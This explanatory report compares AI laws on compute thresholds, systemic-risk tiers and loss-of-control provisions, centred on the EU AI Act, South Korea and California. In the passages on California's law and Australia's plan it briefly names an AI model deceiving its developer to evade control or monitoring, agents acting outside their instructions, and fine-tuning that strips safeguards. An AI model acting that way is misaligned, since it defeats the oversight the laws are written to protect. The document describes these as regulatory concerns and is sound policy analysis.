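# Compute thresholds, systemic-risk tiers and loss-of-control provisions in national AI laws outside the EU

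## What these provisions are and which countries have AI laws

National AI laws set rules for the companies, public bodies and people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Most of the rules cover ordinary matters, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, labelling synthetic video, or keeping records on software that helps decide who gets a loan. Some governments also put extra duties on the developers of the most capable models because they think these models can do great harm, whatever their developers intended. The best-known law to do this is the European Union's AI Act, which has special rules for the strongest general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Such rules are rare outside the EU.

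These laws use three kinds of provision, often in combination. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law presumes or imposes extra duties. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A tier for the riskiest models is a legal class with its own duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, has a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A loss-of-control provision covers AI systems that escape the control of the people responsible for them. California, for instance, requires large developers to report certain incidents of this kind.

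A threshold usually determines which models fall into a tier, but a legislature can create a tier without one. For example, a South Korean bill of August 2026 would let the state designate high-risk models itself on grounds of national security and public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

### Counting operations

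A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations, as the computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. It doesn't include the computation the finished model uses to answer questions.

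In these laws, FLOP always means a total number of operations, not a rate. The two are easy to confuse because engineers also measure chip speed in FLOP per second, often written "FLOPS", which differs only in capitalization from "FLOPs", the plural used in many legal summaries. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ after five million seconds, or about 58 days. With 40,000 chips, the job takes 29 days. The total is still 10²⁶, so the developer's legal position is the same, and using a slower computer only delays the day the developer crosses a compute threshold.

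Some hardware rules set thresholds as rates. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ total operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster.

### Model tiers and use tiers

A model tier is a legal class that depends on the model itself, regardless of its use, while a use tier depends on what an AI system is for.

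South Korea has a tier called "high-impact AI" that is based on how a system is used. The translation in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives employment and loan assessments as examples of what the tier covers. Screening job applicants with a chatbot model is therefore the sort of use that belongs in the tier, while writing poems as a hobby with the same model is not.

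Under a model tier, the developer of a qualifying model owes the extra duties even before it has customers, whether they turn out to be firms or hobbyists and however they use the model. A small model that a firm trained cheaply to sort CVs can fall within a use tier but be far from qualifying for a model tier. So a strict use tier does not by itself cover frontier models (the most capable of their time), and a model tier does little for rejected job applicants.

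All this depends on distinguishing the model from the system around it. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the South Korean government in an August 2026 submission that one large language model can be used in hundreds of different systems, from translation apps to chatbots. BSA complained that South Korea's safety rules don't make clear whether the duties apply to the model or the system, and argued that a training-compute test only makes sense for models.

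Actual statutes are less clear-cut than the chatbot example. South Korea combines its compute threshold with a test of the AI's likely effect on life, physical safety and fundamental rights, so compute alone does not determine whether a system is covered. Vietnam's risk levels depend partly on the sector and on how many people use a system. Kazakhstan's depend on what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. Vietnam's and Kazakhstan's classes are not pure use tiers, but the table below does not count them as model tiers because they apply to systems in use and do not depend on how powerful the underlying model is.

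### Loss of control and human oversight

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control and nobody can readily correct or stop it. California's frontier AI law has one of the plainest provisions on this. According to BSA's summary, the "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report include loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to evade control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

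Many more laws contain a human oversight duty, which requires that a person be able to supervise or override a system in a particular use. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a full translation on the Vietnamese government's news portal, contains a typical example, which requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and intervene. For the recruitment firm, this would mean that a member of staff can review a rejection and reverse it. The duty assumes that the override works, while a loss-of-control provision covers cases where it fails or the system has found a way around it. Vietnam also prohibits obstructing or disabling oversight mechanisms, but that ban is on tampering by people.

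Kazakhstan's law is hard to classify. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), read here in the unofficial English translation on a government website, requires "continuous control" over AI systems throughout their life. It also includes a class of highly autonomous systems, whose decisions a person cannot correct or cancel, and leaves the detailed rules for them to other laws. But this class describes a system's design, and the law has no specific rule for a system that escapes controls it was supposed to have. The table therefore records the law as a near miss, though a reader with a broader definition of "loss-of-control provision" could fairly disagree.

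### Statutes, decrees, bills, plans and guidance

Whether a country counts as having a compute threshold depends a lot on the type of document that contains the number. South Korea is a useful example because it has almost every type. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's account of the September 2025 drafts, gives their order as act, decree, notices and guidelines.

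A statute, or act, is a law passed by a legislature. Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act is titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety" (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026). An implementing decree is a binding text that the executive issues to fill in a statute's details. The figure of 10²⁶ is in the decree, so the government can change it without a vote in parliament. Ministerial notices rank below the decree but are also binding. The notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duties was still a draft in August 2026, when BSA commented on it and urged the ministry to wait. Guidelines rank lowest and are not binding, although officials write them to influence what companies do.

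A bill is a proposal before a legislature. 안 counted nine bills to amend the South Korean act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and most bills in any country change or fail before they become law. For example, Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reported a draft that prohibited fully autonomous systems outright, but the law the president signed has no such ban.

An announced plan is weaker still, since there is no text to vote on. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (ZDNet Korea, mid-November), reported that the Australian government intends to require independent assessments and incident reports from frontier AI companies, partly because of the risk that AI agents act outside their instructions. The government has not yet decided exactly who the rules would cover or when they would take effect. Such plans do not always lead to a bill. In Britain, the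 Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

Non-binding guidance can resemble law. Japan's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2025), AI guidelines for business from two ministries (総務省 and 経済産業省), has a separate part for companies that deal with advanced AI systems. This is something like a model tier, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The 2025 versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and India's AI Governance Guidelines both name loss of control as a risk, and they are also non-binding.

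An AI law that has been signed may not yet be in effect or fully enforced. The president of Kazakhstan signed the country's AI law on 17 November 2025, but it took effect only on 18 January 2026 (EY, 2025). Authorities may also delay enforcement after a law takes effect. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, the South Korean ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from 2026, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

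### Where twelve countries stand

The table shows the situation in December 2026. Rows with an earlier date may no longer be current. Brazil's date comes from *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. "None" means there is no such provision in binding national law or, for Brazil, in the bill.

| Country | Legal status | Compute threshold | Model tier | Loss-of-control provision |
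|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Act and decree in force since 22 January 2026; most fines on hold | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two further tests | Yes, "high-performance AI" | None by name; general duty to manage risks and incidents |
| Vietnam | Act in force since 1 March 2026 | None | None; three risk levels for systems | None; human oversight duty |
| Kazakhstan | Act in force since 18 January 2026 | None | None; classes by risk and by autonomy | Near miss: "continuous control" and a class for highly autonomous systems |
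| Japan | Act fully in force since September 2025 | None | None; guidance on advanced systems | None |
| Taiwan | Basic act in force since January 2026 | None | None | None |
| China | No general AI statute at the end of 2025; binding rules for generative AI since 2023 | None | None | None; named as a risk in guidance |
| Brazil | Bill, still pending in April 2026 | None | Proposed duties for general-purpose systems in the Senate's 2024 text | None; human oversight |
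| Australia | Plan, announced by mid-November 2026 | Undecided | Planned, for frontier AI companies | Undecided; agents acting outside instructions are a stated reason for the plan |
| United Kingdom | No bill as of May 2026 | None | Promised in 2024, not introduced | None |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | None | None | None |
| India | Non-binding guidelines of November 2025 | None | None | None; named as a risk in guidance |
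| United States | No federal frontier-model statute; California's law in force, New York's from 2027 | Federal: none. California: 10²⁶ FLOP | Federal: none. California and New York: yes | Federal: none. California: incident reports |

Five of the twelve countries have a general AI statute in force. Of these, only South Korea's has a compute threshold or a model tier, and none has a clear provision on loss of control. All five legislatures passed their laws after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a compute threshold and a tier for models with systemic risk, so they already had an example of both. The rest of the comparison addresses why so few national statutes contain these provisions.

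## The EU's tier for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter from its rules on uses such as hiring and medicine. The duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its questions and answers on the Act that these duties apply wherever the company is based. American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe therefore owe the same duties as European ones. The Commission enforces this chapter itself, through its AI Office.

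### How a model enters the tier

A provider first has to work out whether its model is general-purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this, but under the Commission's guidelines a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. However, the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

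The Act then singles out models with systemic risk. Its definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market. That effect can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that other firms build on the model.

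The classification therefore depends on the meaning of "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model that led the field in 2024 may fall far short in 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of an online edition of the Act current on 27 July 2026, states that the assessment should use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks.

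That test is hard to apply, and Article 51 adds a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the South Korean and Californian figures. The developer in the earlier example, who needs about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with 20,000 chips, would pass 10²⁵ in under six days.

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption with evidence, but a model below the threshold is not automatically exempt, because the underlying test is about capabilities. A model trained efficiently with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would meet the test if it matched the capabilities of the leading models.

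The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability test, or of learning that it will. The second date often sets the deadline, because developers reserve chips and plan training runs long in advance and so usually know that they will cross 10²⁵ well before they do. The notice can therefore fall due before the model exists. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model itself.

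When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. Under the Commission's guidelines, the argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. On that reading, the argument best fits a model that used a great deal of computation but turned out mediocre. A promise to sell a strong model only to careful customers would probably not be enough.

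The Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in the systemic-risk tier. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The list of criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, begins with the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If the compute figure is missing, the Commission can use estimates of the cost, duration or energy consumption of training.

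The rest of the annex covers benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered end-users is also a criterion. These last two criteria have little to do with how powerful a model is, so the Commission could use them to argue that a fairly ordinary model belongs in the tier because so much of the economy depends on it. The annex gives no weights and no passing score, so a provider below 10²⁵ FLOP can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but it needs new and detailed reasons.

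### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, whether or not it has systemic risk. Most of its duties are about information. In the text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own legal duties;
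- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on the AI Office's template.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities. Under Article 54, those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The law firm Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists this requirement alongside the other duties.

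An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties on the list if it releases its model under a free licence and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must meet those first two duties as well as the duties of the higher tier.

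Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also keep the models and their physical infrastructure adequately secure against theft and attack.

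The risk duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so it can include problems that arise inside the company before any customer has access. But the four duties are broad. Article 55 doesn't list required tests or set a level of risk at which a provider must stop, and a provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

Article 55 of the Act imposes incident reporting and cybersecurity duties only on providers in the higher tier, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* lists them among the duties of all general-purpose providers. The page is still useful for its main subject, the right of firms that build on a model to complain to the Commission about the model's provider.

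### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific ones. Its first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53 and are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

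The safety chapter has four risks that a signatory must always examine:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
2. loss of control;
3. offensive cyber capabilities;
4. harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Act's articles contain no such list, and Articles 51 to 55 don't mention loss of control.

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will evaluate its models and what levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with its own acceptance criteria, and adds safeguards where the model falls short. It reports the results to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. A signatory's first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical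 infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

Some commitments cover a company's internal organisation. The eighth requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how companies should interpret this commitment and includes a detailed checklist.

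The Code is voluntary, but its legal effect gives companies a reason to sign. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, a signatory can discuss whether it has kept its commitments, while a company outside the Code must persuade the Commission that its own methods satisfy Article 55. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In the summer of 2025, however, Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

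One weakness is that companies still make many of the important decisions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argued that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to write down and justify their acceptance criteria. But it does not set the criteria, so two signatories could accept quite different levels of the same risk.

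### Fines and enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion, while one with €200 million could pay up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, or refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation. When it sets the amount, it must take into account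 commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for not complying. For a large company, this power over the market may be the more drastic one.

So far the Commission prefers dialogue to formal enforcement. The AI Office calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice, and it plans to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. Its capacity for formal enforcement is also limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported for The Next Web in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU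 AI Act Newsletter #112*.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It does not change Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but not those for general-purpose models, so the EU can enforce the duties for models more than a year before most of the duties for high-risk uses.

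The Omnibus also makes minor changes. It amends Article 56(6) to remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU, which could have extended a code beyond its signatories. The Commission must still assess whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. The Omnibus also requires adequate resources for the AI Office and lets its officials enter business premises to inspect AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. For the model itself, the Commission still relies on its older powers to demand documents, run evaluations and request corrective measures.

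### The dispute over 10²⁵

The EU's legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, when few models were close to it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an April article from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

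The case for updating the compute threshold starts from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models. The threshold itself is fixed, so the presumption covers more and more models that are far behind the most advanced ones. Each of their providers must then notify the Commission and either accept the duties or argue for an exception, and a small evaluation unit has to handle the notifications and arguments. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, also supports an update, since it calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (quoted from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy).

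However, frequent changes to the threshold would make it harder for companies to plan training runs and compliance budgets. It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so ordinary models start to cross the threshold, which favours raising it. Better algorithms let developers build a capable model with less computation, which favours lowering the threshold or at least making more use of designation.

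The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) requires it to do so "when necessary" through a delegated act, a binding measure that alters details the legislators have left to the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one blocks the change. If the Commission sent them an act in December 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

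There is no public sign of such an act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. The consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, which appears unchanged as of December.

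### Five features for comparison

Laws elsewhere can resemble the EU's in one respect and differ in the rest, so even a law with the same threshold may require different things of developers. Comparing the laws on five features is more exact.

| Feature | What to ask of another law | The EU's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What brings a model into the tier, and who can change it? | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation; the Commission can amend the number |
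| Rebuttal | Can a developer above the line get out? | Yes, exceptionally, with the burden of proof on the provider |
| Duties | What must the developer do that others need not? | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
| Named risks | Which dangers must it examine, and is the list binding? | Four, in a voluntary code |
| Enforcement | Who can act, since when, and with what penalties? | The Commission, since 2 August 2026; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal from the market |

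## Training compute as a legal trigger

The EU, South Korea and California each use a training compute threshold, measured in FLOP, to help decide which developers owe extra duties. Training compute appeals to lawmakers in large part because a developer can estimate it with one multiplication before training starts. However, it has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

### The calculation

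The usual approximation for training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

The 6 counts the arithmetic operations for one parameter and one token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the model to trace the error. This backward pass takes two more multiply-and-add steps per parameter, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to work out how the parameter should change. Those steps add four operations, for a total of six.

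The table applies the formula to three models. The last column assumes the same 20,000 chips as before, which together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

| Model | N | D | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | 2 days |
| B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | 22 days |
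| C | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes | 69 days |

Model B has the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, also estimates that Llama 3.1-405B's training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would trigger the EU's presumption but fall below the South Korean and Californian thresholds.

N includes only the parameters active for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. If Model C had a trillion parameters but used only 50 billion of them per token, its training compute would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

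The formula describes pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Generating these attempts adds about 2N operations per token, since generation needs no backward pass. A developer near a threshold therefore has to add up the compute from several stages and needs to know which stages count under the law.

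### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for using training compute as a legal trigger rests on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers spend more computation on training them. Lawmakers who worry about powerful models would prefer to measure that power directly, but they can't test a model before it exists. A developer can, however, calculate training compute in advance from its plans. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends compute as an initial filter to identify potentially risky general-purpose models for closer scrutiny. A group of influential scholars in China has also called for compute thresholds, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

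Another reason to use training compute as a trigger is that its cost keeps small developers below the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the bill was $30 million, then at the same price 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $8 million and 10²⁶ about $80 million. A university group or start-up that builds on someone else's model is far below both thresholds and can tell this without legal advice. This protection weakens as chips improve, however. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that progress in hardware and software would lower the cost of any given level of capability and so erode many rules of this kind.

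The Institute for Law & AI argues that a good threshold is clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and that compute currently meets these criteria better than thresholds based on the developer's size. But compute is much harder to measure from outside a company, because developers usually keep their totals secret. Epoch AI often has to infer them from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. In practice, a compute threshold relies on honest reporting by developers or on a regulator with the power to demand their records.

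### What the total misses

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a correspondingly large increase in compute. On Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released in December. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used almost the same training compute, 3.6 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored only 137, although Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These estimates are rough, and Anthropic tested its own models in more favourable settings than OpenAI's, so the exact gaps are unreliable. But the comparison suggests that ranking models by compute can put a weaker model above a stronger one.

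Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is even harder for a threshold to handle. Suppose Model C generates ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, and Model A's developer uses them as half of its training data. Training Model A still takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but generating the text took another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10¹³ tokens at 2 × 10¹² FLOP each). If the law counts both, Model A's total is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. If the law counts only Model A's own training, the model stays well below the threshold, even though it may have learned much of what Model C can do. A developer that bought the text from another company may also not know how much computation went into it.

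Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, raises a similar problem. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For Model B that means less than 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is small compared with any threshold but might be enough to teach the model to write malicious software or to remove its safeguards. A legislature could count the original model's compute as well, but then a hobbyist who adapts Model B to translate recipes would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting only the new compute would leave dangerous modifications outside the law. Pistillo and Villalobos treat fine-tuning as one of several legal loopholes. Another is to build a large model from the parameters of a smaller, already trained one.

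The training-compute total excludes computation at run time. Model A needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce one token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes 6 × 10¹³. A user who lets it reason for ten million tokens uses 10,000 times as much computation and may get a far better answer, but Model A's training compute stays the same. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds, since extra computation at run time might make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. The paper reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize, a contest based on reasoning puzzles, showing that performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in run-time computation.

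According to the same paper, however, a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more computation without substantial new research. Heavy reasoning also costs money on every question, which gives some protection against mass misuse, though less against a well-funded attacker with one important target. Still, run-time computation is hard to write into a threshold, because the model's legal class would then depend on how each customer uses it, which the developer can't know in advance.

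### Algorithmic progress and Anthropic's disclosure

The most serious problem with a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over three years that compounds to a factor of 216, so a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 4.6 × 10²³, and one that takes 10²⁵ would take 4.6 × 10²². The second figure is less than half of the 10²³ FLOP at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

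At this rate, a developer could match Model C with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about five weeks, and with less than 10²⁵ after about 17 months. A legislature can easily take longer than that to pass a bill.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. At threefold a year, the gain over three years would be 27-fold, and a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would still need 3.7 × 10²⁴. Gains at the frontier also may not carry over fully to small training runs, because many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique saves only about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Someone trying to copy today's best model with a fraction of the compute would then get less help from those improvements than the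 average suggests. But even at the slower rate, the compute needed for a capability would fall from above a fixed threshold to below it within a few years.

Anthropic provided the best direct evidence on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He attributed this to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he also said that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification by Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish that the total for the Claude models includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

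Because Anthropic said "most", its statement is consistent with its largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the first Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If its real total is close to that, the 10²⁶ threshold still covers the strongest models but not the tier just below, at least for now. Anthropic hasn't published totals for individual models, so outsiders can't check.

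Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's statute, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as an example of something that a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left unregulated. He also said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic therefore seems to be asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, though a rich company can also afford to comply more easily than its smaller rivals.

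### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but that it could not confidently rule out. Only two of the 33 estimates exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, those for xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶). Epoch AI labels the Opus figure speculative, and it seems even less reliable now that Anthropic has said outsiders usually overestimate its training compute. The list excludes fine-tuned versions, so a regulator who counted every version separately would get a higher number.

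Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates its count of "over 30" to June 2025, about eighteen months ago, and forecasts from that year projected steep growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 was 235. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) separately forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

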